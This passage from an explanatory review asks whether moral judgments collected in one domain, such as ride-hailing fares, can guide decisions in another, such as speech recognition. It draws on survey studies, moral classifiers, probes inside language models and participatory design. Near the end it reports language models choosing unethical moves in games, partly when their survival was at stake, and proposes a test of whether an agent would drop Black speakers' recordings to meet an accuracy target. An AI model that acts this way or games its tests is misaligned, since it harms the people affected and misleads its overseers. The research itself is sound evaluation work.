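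Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers from each session and applied the models to every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person from different days agreed on 79.6 per cent of the pairs. Models of two different people, each fitted to all of that person's sessions, agreed on 73.4 per cent. This suggests that people agree with themselves only slightly more than with strangers, though some of the disagreement between daily models arises because each was fitted to only about 60 answers.

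To estimate how much, the researchers invented a decision-maker that always follows the same rule, and fitted models to its answers in the same way. Those models agreed on 88.6 per cent of the pairs, so more than half of the disagreement within a person would have appeared even if people had been perfectly consistent. Boerstler and colleagues take the remaining 9 points as evidence that people changed how they decide from day to day. But the invented decision-maker never makes mistakes, so random slips by people with unchanging weights could also produce such a difference.

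### Rules, second thoughts and coin flips

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans about who should get a kidney, to find out the reasons behind such choices. Each discussed three pairs of patients, including two from the cases on which Boerstler's respondents had wavered.

A weighted sum fits some of the participants' reasoning badly. Half used thresholds or otherwise didn't count a feature in proportion to its amount. One person thought losing a parent was an enormous harm whether it happened to one child or two, so what mattered was whether a patient had any dependents. Others ignored small differences or counted only young dependents. Some added up points for each patient, while others narrowed the choice to a single feature. Many said assigning weights came closest to what they did, but they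 could say only which features mattered more, not by how much.

Several thresholds also depended on facts about kidneys. The interviewers had told people that patients on dialysis live for 5 to 10 years on average, and some of those interviewed then counted time on the waiting list only once it reached that range. A ride-hailing survey could produce a threshold just as specific to its subject, for instance if people start to object to a wait when it would make them miss a train.

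Even a very complicated rule gives the same answer to the same case, so complicated rules alone can't explain why people contradict themselves. The interviews suggest other reasons. Four people changed their minds while they talked. One had said that a patient's working hours shouldn't matter, then began to treat them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Six were unsure of their judgments, and some wanted information that the description left out. If a person fills such a gap with one assumption today and another next week, her answer may change although her values haven't. The same could happen with a ride-hailing case if the description omits why drivers avoid a neighbourhood.

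Most surveys of this kind force people to choose, which hides their hesitation. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared people's answers to kidney cases with those of language models from 2024 and 2025. When flipping a coin was an option, people chose it significantly more often than the models, most of which hardly ever did. Replacing the coin flip with "I need more information" made little difference. The models generally agreed with people on easy cases, but on Boerstler's controversial ones they often favoured the patient most people had rejected.

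Dickerson and colleagues then trained four smaller models on the answers of 132 people, using 30 answers from each person and testing on another 10. The best of the four improved from 58 to 77 per cent accuracy when it had to pick a patient, and from 45 to 66 per cent when it could also flip a coin. The lower scores in the second test are partly to be expected, because it is harder to guess right among three answers than two. But the models also predicted coin flips poorly. More than 60 per cent of the flips they predicted were in cases where the person had picked a patient, and they missed more than three quarters of the flips that people made.

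Newer models may give uncertain answers more often. Still, a company that asked a language model instead of speakers could get a firm verdict on the very recognisers that speakers are undecided about. A forced-choice survey of people has a milder version of this fault, because people who are undecided between two dispatch systems may choose at random, and their choices are recorded as preferences and used to estimate b.

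### When one judgment changes the next

Psychologists also use "transfer" to mean that judging one case changes how people judge the next. A survey that asks about both ride-hailing and speech recognition may cause this effect.

Wiegmann and Waldmann (2014), in *Transfer effects between moral dilemmas*, studied these effects with two well-known cases. In both, a runaway train is about to kill three people. In Push, the only way to stop it is to throw a heavy person off a bridge onto the track. In Switch, a bystander can divert the train onto another track, where it will kill one person. People rated whether someone should act, from 1 ("certainly no") to 6 ("certainly yes"). Half read Push first and half read Switch first.

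The table gives the average ratings, along with those from a later experiment that used stories about a burning house, a shark attack and poisonous fumes in a hospital. Each story had one version like Push and one like Switch.

| Case | Judged first | Judged second |
|---|---|---|
| Push | 2.40 | 2.45 |
| Switch | 4.40 | 3.51 |
| Other stories, like Push | 2.60 | 2.69 |
| Other stories, like Switch | 3.87 | 3.33 |

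Reading Push made people less willing to divert the train in Switch, but reading Switch didn't change their view of Push. A simple wish to be consistent can't explain this, because it should affect both judgments.

Wiegmann and Waldmann explain the asymmetry by the causal structure of each story. In Push, one person's death is the means of saving the three, so nobody can trace the steps from the action to the rescue without including the death. In Switch, diverting the train saves the three and also kills the one, but the death does nothing to save anyone. People can therefore attend to either the rescue or the killing in Switch, and they normally attend to the rescue. Push draws their attention to the killing, and they then notice the killing in Switch. Switch can't draw their attention to the rescue alone in Push, because that rescue depends on the killing.

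Another experiment supports this account. People rated each action on a scale from 1 (a clear case of killing) to 6 (a clear case of saving), and the rating of Switch fell from 3.95 to 3.13 when it came after Push. A rival explanation is that people feel sure about Push and unsure about Switch, so only their judgment of Switch can change. To test this, Wiegmann and Waldmann raised the number of people saved to 1,000, which moved Push towards the middle of the scale and Switch towards the top. If confidence were the cause, Switch should now have changed the rating of Push. Switch still had no effect on Push, and Push lowered the rating of Switch from 4.94 to 3.66.

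The effect also appeared when the two stories had different settings. A shark story could change how people judged a fire story, and the published averages drop by about half a point whether or not the settings matched. But these settings are much closer to each other than ride-hailing is to speech recognition. In every story, three people are in danger and saving them means one person dies. Wiegmann and Waldmann expect some effects to be smaller when less is at stake, such as money. They did not test how long the effect lasts.

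Applying the theory to a survey about software is therefore a guess, but it gives a definite prediction. If a ride-hailing company overcharges one district to pay for cheap fares in another, the overcharge is the means to the benefit, as in Push. A speech recogniser that works well for most speakers and badly for some is more like Switch, because the bad transcripts don't help produce the good ones. If the theory extends this far, people who read about the fares first will pay more attention to the speakers whom the recogniser fails and judge it more harshly, but reading about the recogniser first won't change how people judge the fares.

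The company could easily mistake this order effect for evidence that the judgment transfers. The average ratings of Push and Switch were 1.95 points apart among people who read Switch first, but only 1.11 points apart among those who read Push first. Asking about rides before speech could similarly bring the two judgments closer together.

Having half the respondents start with speech recognition would reveal the order effect but not remove it. The average of the two ratings of Switch is about 4, which matches neither how people rate it on its own nor how they rate it after Push. People's answers to their first case are free of the effect, but comparing only those means comparing different people again. Waiting some weeks between the two domains would help only if the effect wears off by then.

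The later judgment may be the better one. Someone who objects to a speech recogniser after reading about ride-hailing fares may have noticed something she had overlooked. If she has, the company would want her second judgment, provided she still held it a month later. Casuists arrange cases in a chain partly to help people notice what they have missed.

### Noise or no settled view

An engineer might regard this instability as noise. On this view, people have fixed weights but sometimes make random errors in applying them, so the remedy is to collect more answers. Boerstler's finding that people waver on close calls fits this view well, because the scoring formula predicts it. The errors also have little effect on b if they change the weights of the average and the gap in the same proportion, since b is the ratio of those weights.

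Random errors in people's answers distort the share who choose each option. Suppose 70 per cent of people prefer the more equal system in both domains, but everyone gives the opposite of their real preference 14 per cent of the time about rides and 25 per cent of the time about speech recognition, which they find harder to judge. The survey will report 64 per cent for rides and 60 per cent for speech recognition. Adding respondents will make both figures more precise but won't bring either closer to 70.

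Some of the instability appears to be real change rather than noise. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, put kidney choices to 404 people in three to five sessions. On average, people changed 6 to 20 per cent of their answers to repeated pairs, depending on the pair. Models fitted to a person's separate sessions agreed less the more time had passed between the sessions. Random slips would be as common after one day as after ten, so this points to real change, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). Models of the least stable people also tended to become less accurate over time, and their error rate was on average 16 percentage points higher than that of models of the most stable people.

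Other people came to rely on fewer features from one session to the next. They may have been tired, or may have worked out what mattered to them. A company should ignore the change in the first case and follow it in the second, but Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't distinguish the two from choices alone, so they also have to ask for reasons.

Some people may have had no view at all before they were asked. The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that on several issues, people's answers to the same question at different times were barely related. The psychologist Paul Slovic later argued that people often construct a preference on the spot from whatever comes to mind. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, apply both ideas to the human ratings that developers use to train chatbots. They accept that someone who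 picks A in 75 per cent of contexts can be said to have a weak preference for A. But the same figure can arise because the person is reacting to the wording or the order of the options. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) adds that averaging ratings doesn't remove such errors, because they push many people in the same direction.

Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether inconsistent raters add only noise. When they removed the most inconsistent ones, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts, and average ratings moved by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. Having fewer raters would change some verdicts by chance, but a shift of this size suggests that the inconsistent raters also biased the results.

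Removing respondents who waver isn't a neutral correction, though. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) asks whether the "true" values that such corrections are meant to recover exist, and warns that someone could use the corrections to discard inconvenient answers. A speech company that dropped every wavering respondent might lose the people who took both sides of the question seriously.

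For transfer, why someone wavers matters more than how often. A person who wavers between X and Y because her weight is close to one third has a view, and a company can apply that weight to speech recognisers if it is the same there. A person who thinks of late buses one day and underpaid drivers the next bases her answers on considerations that may never occur to her when she is asked about transcripts. Ghafouri and colleagues expect such answers to generalise poorly to new contexts. A person who has never thought about the matter and answers to be polite has no judgment to transfer.

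Researchers can partly separate these cases by changing the options. Someone who wavers only because the choice is close should stop when researchers make X's gap much larger and change nothing else. If she still wavers, or if her answer depends on whether the wording is "4 minutes longer" or "twice as long", a fitted weight won't represent her view. Researchers could also let people answer "I can't decide", and repeat a few questions some weeks later.

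A perfectly consistent person may still use different standards in the two domains. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every test of consistency, even though the researcher may have meant something else. Similarly, a respondent might take a "fair" fare to be the same price for the same distance, and a "fair" speech recogniser to be one that everyone can use. She would give the same answers every week, but a researcher could not infer from her answers about fares how well the recogniser has to work.

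## Whether models trained on moral labels work on new material

A trained classifier gives the same answer to the same text every time, so it has none of the inconsistency found in surveys of people. But it may have learned something other than what its makers intended, and they may not notice until they run it on material unlike its training data. Suppose the speech company obtains thousands of messages from ride-hailing passengers, each labelled by whether the writer objects to something unfair. It could train a classifier on these messages and run it on complaints about its recogniser. Researchers have tried such reuse with political tweets, moral dilemmas and economic games, but not with ride-hailing and speech recognition.

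### Seven debates on Twitter

Liscio, Dondera and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-Domain Classification of Moral Values*, made the first extensive comparison. They used 35,108 tweets about seven subjects, including Black Lives Matter, the 2016 US presidential election and Hurricane Sandy. Annotators had marked the moral values in each tweet using categories from moral foundations theory, which traces human morality to a few innate concerns. The 11 labels were care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, an opposite for each, such as harm or cheating, and "nonmoral". A label records what a tweet is concerned about, not whether its writer is right.

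The researchers treated each subject as a domain and trained BERT, an early language model, in four ways: on six subjects, on the seventh alone, on the six and then the seventh, and on all seven together. They used each subject as the seventh in turn.

They scored the results with F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the classifier's predicted labels that are correct, and recall is the share of tweets deserving a label that the classifier finds.

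F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table gives two averages of F1, in per cent. One weights each label by how common it is, and the other weights all labels equally, so a rare value such as purity counts as much as "nonmoral".

| Training | New subject, weighted | New subject, equal | Six other subjects, weighted | Six other subjects, equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six other subjects | 64.8 | 45.1 | 73.4 | 66.1 |
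| New subject only | 73.1 | 46.7 | 53.3 | 30.7 |
| Six others, then the new one | 74.2 | 54.2 | 66.2 | 54.9 |
| All seven together | 73.5 | 53.3 | 73.3 | 66.2 |
| None (always "nonmoral") | 46.0 | 5.6 | 45.9 | 5.9 |

On average, a classifier that had never seen a tweet about the new subject closed about 70 per cent of the gap between the floor of 46.0 and the 73.1 scored by a classifier trained on that subject. But on a collection of hate speech and on the Baltimore protests, it had a lower weighted score than a program that always answers "nonmoral".

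Models trained on one subject and tested on six others did much worse, with a weighted score of 53.3 against a floor of 45.9. A company with only ride-hailing messages is in this position, and would do better if it also had labelled complaints about several other services, such as deliveries, hotels and banks.

Old data can still reduce the amount of new labelling needed. A classifier trained on six subjects and then on a tenth of the tweets about the seventh did about as well as one trained only on nine tenths of those tweets. By analogy, the speech company might need a few hundred labelled complaints about its recogniser instead of a few thousand.

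The extra training makes the classifiers worse on the subjects they learned earlier, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A neural network stores what it has learned in one set of internal numbers. Further training adjusts those numbers to reduce errors on the new examples, without penalising new errors on the old ones. After training on the seventh subject, the classifiers' average score on the other six fell from 73.4 to 66.2, or from 66.1 to 54.9 with every label counted equally.

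The amount of forgetting depended on the new material. Training on the tweets about Black Lives Matter, which express many different values, lowered the weighted score on the other subjects by only 2 points. Training on the hate speech collection, in which more than four fifths of the labels are "nonmoral", lowered it by over 14 points and the equal-weight score by over 24. A speech company can ignore this if it no longer needs to classify ride-hailing messages. If it wants one classifier for both products, it should keep those messages and train on everything together, which caused almost no forgetting in the experiment.

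### Words that point to different values

One reason for the losses is that people express the same value differently in different debates. Liscio and colleagues give the example of safety, which means speed limits and seat belts in a discussion of driving, but masks and distance in a discussion of Covid. The same word can also indicate different values. "Taxes" may signal a concern with authority on a libertarian blog and a concern with community on a socialist one.

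Liscio, Araque and colleagues (2023), in *What does a Text Classifier Learn about Morality?*, built Tomea, a method that finds such differences by comparing two classifiers, each trained on a different debate. For every tweet, it removes words in all possible combinations and calculates how much each word raises or lowers the chance of a label such as "betrayal". It then adds up these effects over all the tweets to get each word's impact on each label.

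Tomea then takes the words that occur in both debates, puts their impacts on a common scale and calculates a distance for each label:

distance = √((a₁ − b₁)² + … + (aₙ − bₙ)²) / n

Here n is the number of shared words, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the impacts of word i in the two debates. The word "driver" would probably add to the distance between ride-hailing and speech recognition. In a passenger's complaint it often means the person accused of cheating, while in a complaint about a recogniser it may mean the software that runs the microphone.

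Dividing by n is meant to give smaller distances to pairs of debates that share more words. If every shared word differs by one unit, the distance is 0.1 with 100 shared words and 0.05 with 400. A small distance can therefore result from a large shared vocabulary as well as from similar use of the shared words.

To check the method, the researchers showed 159 people the most important words for one moral value in three debates and asked which debates were most alike. Their agreement with Tomea varied by moral value but little by debate. Tomea's distances also correlated strongly with how well each classifier did on the other debates. The speech company could thus use Tomea to find out that passengers' vocabulary is a poor guide, but only after labelling enough speech complaints to train the second classifier.

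### From Twitter to Reddit and back

An overall score can hide a model's failure on the label a company needs. Naranbat, Mohammadi Ziabari and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Metric Design Exploration in Multi-Domain Moral Sentiment Classification using Transformer-Based Models*, trained BERT and DistilBERT, a smaller version of it, on posts from either Twitter or Reddit and tested them on both. The figures here are for DistilBERT, and BERT's were similar.

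A classifier trained on Reddit had an F1 for fairness of 0.50 on Reddit but 0.34 on Twitter. Its weighted F1 across all labels fell only from 0.69 to 0.67, largely because it scored high on non-moral posts, which are the most common.

Transfer in the other direction, from Twitter to Reddit, was far worse. The classifier trained on Twitter had a recall for authority of 0.38 on Twitter but about 0.01 on Reddit, so it missed about 99 of every 100 Reddit posts that expressed a concern with authority. Its recall on Reddit for care, fairness and loyalty was 0.05 or less. It still gave exactly the right set of labels to 64 per cent of Reddit posts, because it called nearly everything non-moral and most of the posts were non-moral. A speech company that looked only at the 64 per cent might install a program that misses 19 out of 20 complaints about unfairness.

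Part of this loss may come from differences in the labels. The Twitter annotators had separate labels for fairness and cheating, while the Reddit annotators had no label for cheating and divided fairness into equality and proportionality. To match the collections, Naranbat and colleagues merged the two Reddit labels into "fairness" and left out posts with labels that only one collection used. An angry post about being cheated may therefore count as "fairness" on Reddit but be missing from the Twitter training data. If so, the label's meaning changed along with the website, which is concept shift as well as covariate shift.

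The speech company could easily repeat this mistake. If one team asks annotators to mark "unfair prices" and another asks them to mark "unequal service", the two labels mean different things even if both are called "unfairness".

### Directions and cut-offs inside language models

BERT is small and old, and a model trained on far more text might represent fairness in a more general way. Researchers can look for such a representation in the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, did this with small open models from the OLMo family.

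At each of its 16 layers, the smallest model turns a text into 2,048 numbers, h₁ to h₂₀₄₈. A linear probe is a simple classifier that works on these numbers:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₂₀₄₈h₂₀₄₈ + c

The probe classifies a text as involving a moral concern if its score is above zero. The weights w₁ to w₂₀₄₈ define a direction along which texts with that concern should lie further out than texts without it, and the constant c sets the cut-off. Reblitz-Richardson trained separate probes for care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty, each on 32 pairs of sentences. One sentence in each pair involved the concern, and the other was neutral but similar in topic, length and grammar.

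The probes were almost always right about new sentences of the same kind. A harder test used short stories about dilemmas, such as one in which a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the rules would mean hours more agony. With their original cut-offs, the authority and loyalty probes did little better than chance, though the care and fairness probes still worked well.

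Reblitz-Richardson then ignored the cut-offs and checked only whether each story scored higher than its neutral counterpart. For every concern, the story scored higher more than 95 per cent of the time, so the directions had carried over even though the cut-offs had not.

A probe can rank new material correctly and still misclassify it. Suppose moral sentences score about 3 and neutral ones about 1, so the probe learns a cut-off of 2. If the style of the stories lowers all scores, moral stories may score 1.8 and neutral ones 0.5. The moral stories still score higher, but both kinds fall below the cut-off, so the probe classifies them all as neutral. The rule "no gap above 3" failed for a similar reason when it was applied to errors in percentage points instead of waits in minutes.

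Ranking a pair is also easier than judging a single text. Complaints don't come with matching neutral versions, so the speech company would need labelled complaints to set a new cut-off. Moving from plain sentences to short stories is also a small change. When Reblitz-Richardson derived directions from an independent set of moral vignettes, the new directions only slightly resembled the original ones. On a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the similarity was 0.14 for fairness and 0.07 for authority. Much of the difference could be noise, since there were only five vignettes for each concern, but the result is hardly evidence that any set of examples would reveal the same direction for fairness.

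The probes also detect only that a text involves fairness. "The driver charged everyone the same" and "the driver charged me double" both do.

### When the wording gives the answer away

A probe can appear to transfer because the new material shares some wording with the old. In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) studied whether language models represent questions about rules differently from questions about consequences. She added both kinds of question to scenarios from existing collections. The rule questions typically began "Given the social rule that", and the consequence questions "Considering the outcomes and effects". A probe then had to identify which kind of question the model had received from the model's internal numbers.

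The probe got every test item right. Shi then left out each of the four sources of scenarios in turn, training the probe on the other three and testing it on the one left out. It averaged 96.7 per cent on three of the sources but scored 51.7 per cent on the fourth, about the same as guessing. In that source, both kinds of question began with "Given that" and an excuse, so their openings no longer distinguished them.

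For a stricter test, Shi wrote 32 items in new words. The table compares the probe with simpler programs that see only the text.

| Method | Original wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Probe inside the language model | 100% | 59.4% |
| Statistics of single words | 100% | 50.0% |
| Statistics of word pairs | 100% | 43.8% |
| Hand-written list of keywords | 87.9% | 75.0% |

The word-counting programs also scored 100 per cent on the original wording, so the probe's perfect score there was no evidence that it had found anything deeper. On the new items, the probe got 19 of 32 right, a score that coin tosses would match or beat about one time in five. The keyword list did better. Shi claims only that the model is sensitive to how a question frames a moral issue, not that it has adopted a style of moral reasoning.

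That sensitivity can affect the model's verdicts. When Shi shifted the model's activations along the probe's direction, its answers about what was acceptable changed about as much as when she rewrote the question.

A study of ride-hailing and speech recognition could go wrong in the same way. If every unfair case in both surveys contains the phrase "through no fault of their own", a model can rely on that phrase and appear to have transferred a principle. Researchers can guard against this by having someone else rewrite the speech recognition cases and by checking whether a short list of keywords predicts the labels just as well as the model does.

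### From the prisoner's dilemma to cars and prices

The models discussed so far only labelled texts. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) trained models to make choices in one setting and tested them in two very different ones. They made a selfish version and a moral version of GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, by training each on 400 examples of a single game.

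The game was a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees what the first has done. In one example, both players get 81 points if both cooperate and 38 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 34 and the other 90. The selfish version learned to maximise its own expected points, so it betrays a partner who has cooperated and takes 90 instead of 81. The moral version learned to maximise

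½ × own expected points + ½ × own expected points if the other player followed the same plan

The second half is a simple form of Kant's universal law. Betraying a cooperative partner earns 9 extra points. But if both players plan to do this, one gets 34 and the other 90, an average of 62, compared with 81 if both cooperate. The average loss of 19 outweighs the gain of 9, so the moral version cooperates. The training worked within the game. In new rounds, the selfish version never rewarded a partner's cooperation, while the moral version did so 89 per cent of the time.

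The first new setting involved a self-driving car that must either swerve and kill its passenger or stay on course and kill ten pedestrians. Both trained versions always called swerving the moral choice, but the original GPT-4o did too, so this result doesn't show whether the training had any effect. About three quarters of the people who answered this question in an earlier study gave the same answer.

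Differences appeared when Lu and colleagues asked the model to imagine riding with a family member or a coworker and say which car it would buy. The table gives the average likelihood of buying, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Car that saves most lives, with family | Same car, with coworker | Car that protects passengers, with family | Same car, with coworker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | 66 | 71 | 14 | 21 |
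| Selfish version | 20 | 88 | 0 | 1 |
| Moral version | 66 | 67 | 7 | 2 |
| People | 27 | 37 | 46 | 41 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that the preferences learned in the game persisted in the new setting, but the figures support this only weakly. The moral version hardly differs from the original model in its willingness to buy the life-saving car. The selfish version differs a great deal, but not in a selfish way. It is a passenger in both cases, so a purely selfish model should favor the protective car whoever sits beside it. Instead it almost never favored that car, and it accepted a risk to its own life with a coworker but not with a relative.

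The average of 20 is also misleading because it looks like mild reluctance to buy the car, when the model refused in most sessions. The published spread of the answers is the largest possible for that average, so the model answered 100 in a fifth of the sessions and 0 in the rest.

The second new setting was closer to ride-hailing. Two copies of a model set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. Ordinary competition would lead to a price of 1.47, and a monopolist would charge 1.93. When the instructions stressed long-run profit, the original model charged 1.84 on average by the end, the selfish version 1.73 and the moral version 1.64. When the instructions encouraged undercutting, the prices were 1.53, 1.48 and 1.44, respectively.

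The moral version charged the least under both instructions, although the formula it learned should have raised its prices. The formula has a seller consider what it would earn if its competitor did the same, and two sellers who charge the same price earn the most at the monopoly price of 1.93. The formula doesn't include customers. A seller that gave this consideration half the weight should charge more than 1.47 even when encouraged to compete, but the moral version charged less. Something from the training carried over from the game to the market and affected its prices, but apparently not the principle its makers meant to teach.

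The instructions also affected prices at least as much as the training did. Changing the instruction moved prices by 0.20 to 0.31, while the largest difference between the original model and a trained one was 0.20. The exact figures are uncertain because each combination was run only three times. If a company trained a model on fair fares and then told it to protect long-run profit, the instruction would probably change the model's behavior.

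### Choosing what to teach

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) directly rewarded a language model for moral behaviour in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, either for following a rule or for producing good outcomes. Some of the strategies it learned carried over to several other games with simple payoff tables. The training could also make a model give up a selfish strategy it had learned earlier.

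An and Du (2025) object in *MoralReason* that the test games were too similar to the training game to prove much. *Pedagogical Games* reports a more demanding test, in which training on purely numerical games, with no moral language, reduced harmful actions by up to 35 per cent in unrelated interactive environments. Repeated public goods games, in which players decide how much to contribute to a fund that benefits everyone, had this effect, but some other training games did not. As in the survey by Eriksson and colleagues, some sources are much better than others, and so far researchers have identified the better ones by trial and error.

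An and Du tried to teach principles instead of answers. They argue that a model trained only on correct answers can memorise them, so they also rewarded their model for reasoning in the right way. They took 680 dilemmas on which people disagree and used another language model to work out what a utilitarian, a follower of moral duties and a believer in virtue would each do. Then they trained a small model, Qwen-3-4B, to reason and choose like one of the three.

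On dilemmas it had not seen, the model's alignment score rose by 0.757 for utilitarianism and 0.450 for duty. These figures are not increases in the share of correct answers. The score compares the model's agreement with the three theories:

score for theory f = e^(s_f/τ) / (e^(s₁/τ) + e^(s₂/τ) + e^(s₃/τ))

Here s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the rates of agreement with the three theories, each between 0 and 1, and s_f is the rate for the theory being scored. The constant τ determines how much the formula magnifies differences between the rates. If τ were 1, the score could rise by at most about 0.42, so An and Du must have used a smaller value. With τ at 0.05, for instance, a model that agrees with utilitarianism 60 per cent of the time and with each of the other two theories 50 per cent gets a utilitarian score of 0.79.

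The dutiful action was listed first in about 75 per cent of the two-action test dilemmas, so a program that always chose the first action would look quite dutiful. The dilemmas were new to the model but came from the same collection as the training examples, so the improvement is evidence that a model can apply a style of reasoning to more cases of a familiar kind. It doesn't show whether teaching principles works better than teaching examples when the application changes. Jin, Wu and colleagues compared detailed rules with illustrative cases, but also within one application.

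### From verdicts to conduct

A model that judges new cases correctly may still not act on those judgments. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) put language models into games where the most profitable move was unethical, such as breaking a contract or violating users' privacy. The models did not consistently choose the ethical move, and more capable models were not generally better. Their choices depended heavily on the type of game and on whether their survival was at stake.

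Judgment and choice also differed in Lu and colleagues' experiment on self-driving cars. When a family member was on board, the selfish version rated the appropriateness of saving the most lives at 100 out of 100, but its average likelihood of buying a car that would do so was 20. People had a similar gap, with averages of 60 and 27. A stated likelihood of buying doesn't show what a model would do if it could act.

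The moral rating alone would not have revealed this gap. If the speech company wants an AI agent to maintain its recogniser, asking the agent whether unequal error rates are wrong is not enough. The company could also give it a simulated task in which the quickest way to reach an accuracy target is to drop the recordings of Black speakers from the test set, and see whether the agent drops them.

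## Whose judgments they are and what permits their reuse

Suppose that, in the company's tests, a model trained on judgments about ride-hailing predicts what people think of speech recognisers as accurately as a model built for the purpose. The company would then know what people would probably say if asked. It would still need a reason to act on the prediction without asking them, and a reason to think their answers would be right.

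High accuracy can also hide whose views a model gets wrong. Suppose that 88 of every 100 people choose X′, the less equal recogniser in the earlier examples, and the other 12, who speak the dialect that X′ mishears, choose Y′. A model that predicts X′ for everybody is 88 per cent accurate, but it is wrong about every person the gap harms.

### Letting people build the model

412 Food Rescue, a food charity in Pittsburgh, let some of the people affected by its decisions write the rule for allocating donated food. Shops and canteens call the charity when they have food about to expire. An employee picks a food pantry or another organisation to receive it, and a volunteer drives it there. Employees often picked whichever organisation was convenient, and 20 per cent of the organisations received 70 per cent of the donations. The charity wanted software that would share the food more evenly. But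 donors are often in wealthier areas, so sending more food to poorer ones can mean longer drives for volunteers.

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues spent a year on this trade-off with 23 participants, who were staff, volunteers, donors and employees of the recipient organisations (*WeBuildAI*, 2019). The participants compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in features such as distance, local poverty and the time since the last donation. Software fitted weights to each person's choices. Participants could also write their own scoring rule and pick whichever of the two models represented them better.

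When a donation arrives, each person's model ranks the possible recipients, and the software combines the rankings using the Borda voting rule. With m recipients, the one ranked in place k gets m − k points from that model. Suppose one model ranks three pantries A, B, C and another ranks them B, C, A. Pantry A gets 2 + 0 = 2 points, B gets 1 + 2 = 3 and C gets 0 + 1 = 1, so the software recommends B to the employee who makes the decision.

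The combined model, when tested on records of past donations, spread food more evenly than the employees had, without reducing efficiency. The participants trusted it and thought it fair. Lee and colleagues also argue that a policy is more legitimate when people take part in making it, meaning that those who live under it have good reason to support it. A consultant might have produced the same rankings from the charity's records, but a volunteer facing a longer drive would have had less reason to accept them.

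The people who eat the food had no vote. Lee and colleagues explain that these people seldom know where the food comes from and that the charity had no contact details for them, so employees of the pantries and shelters represented their interests. This may have worked well, but it could have changed the outcome. If two pantry clients had voted in the example, and both had ranked the pantries A, C, B, then A would have had 6 points and B and C 3 each. All but one of the participants were white, and Lee and colleagues planned to recruit more people from minorities next.

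A list of "stakeholders" can leave out the people with most at stake. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) examines the official records of a program that Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has used since 2016 to score families' risk of child maltreatment. The "key external stakeholders" in those records were agency staff, caseworkers, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. Other researchers had worked with affected families, but no official document mentions that the designers considered their findings. Similarly, a speech recognition company that says it "consulted users" might mean that it has answers from ride-hailing passengers.

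### Using the same votes elsewhere

412 Food Rescue was expanding its approach to four other cities, including San Francisco and Philadelphia. Moving the Pittsburgh model there would be one of the easiest cases of transfer, since the purpose and the features are the same. The model might predict very well what San Francisco's volunteers want, but they would have no vote in it. Accurate predictions would not make up for that, just as nobody would let an accurate forecast replace an election.

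San Francisco's volunteers could adopt the Pittsburgh model, which would then have authority over them because they had chosen it. Similarly, a speech company could show a rule from ride-hailing to speakers of the dialects its recogniser mistranscribes, and let them accept, change or reject it. This would take less time than building a rule from scratch, but asking the speakers means little unless the company is prepared for them to refuse.

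The people who gave the original answers may also have a say. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) argues that people who contribute parts of an AI system have a legitimate claim on how others use it, although the researchers assembled and ran the paper's own systems centrally and so didn't put this into practice. A volunteer who accepted longer drives so that poorer neighbourhoods would get food hasn't agreed to let a delivery firm use her model to plan its drivers' unpaid detours, nor have passengers who answered questions about fares agreed to let their answers stand in for those of witnesses in court.

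Companies make product decisions every day without holding a vote. That is a reasonable defence for a dictation program that a dissatisfied customer can stop using, but a much weaker one for a court's transcription software, which a witness can't refuse.

### From what people think to what they ought to think

A company that asks the right people may still get a bad answer. *Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021) points out that "values" can mean either what people happen to prefer or what they could defend with good reasons. Machine learning finds what people prefer. Treating those preferences as justified derives an "ought" from an "is", a mistake the paper calls the naturalistic fallacy. For example, the fact that many people behave in racist ways doesn't mean that anyone should.

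Using only "unbiased" people's judgments would not solve this. Research on ethical behaviour finds that people favour themselves and their own group without noticing, and similar influences can affect professional ethicists' judgments about cases. A developer also needs a moral standard to decide who is unbiased, and can't get that standard from the data without circular reasoning.

Kim and colleagues propose a hybrid in which principles do the moral work and observation supplies the facts. They start from an action plan, which consists of an action and the agent's reasons for it. Each principle then yields a test proposition, a statement that must be true if the plan is to be ethical. For the principle of generalisation, which comes from Kant, it is

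◇ₐP(∀x(C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a))

Here a is the agent, C(a) means that the agent's reasons apply, and A(a) means that the agent acts. C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x) means that person x takes those reasons to justify the action, ∀x means "for everyone", and ∧ means "and". P means "it is possible that", and ◇ₐ means "the agent can rationally believe that". So the agent must be able to rationally believe that everyone could adopt the plan while the agent's own reasons still hold.

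Their example is a man who steals a watch because he wants one and can get away with it. If everyone stole on those grounds, shops would tighten their security and he could no longer get away with it, so his plan fails. Whether shops would do so is a factual question that a researcher could investigate by asking shopkeepers. An ambulance driver's plan to save time by using the siren on every trip fails in the same way if other drivers would learn to ignore sirens.

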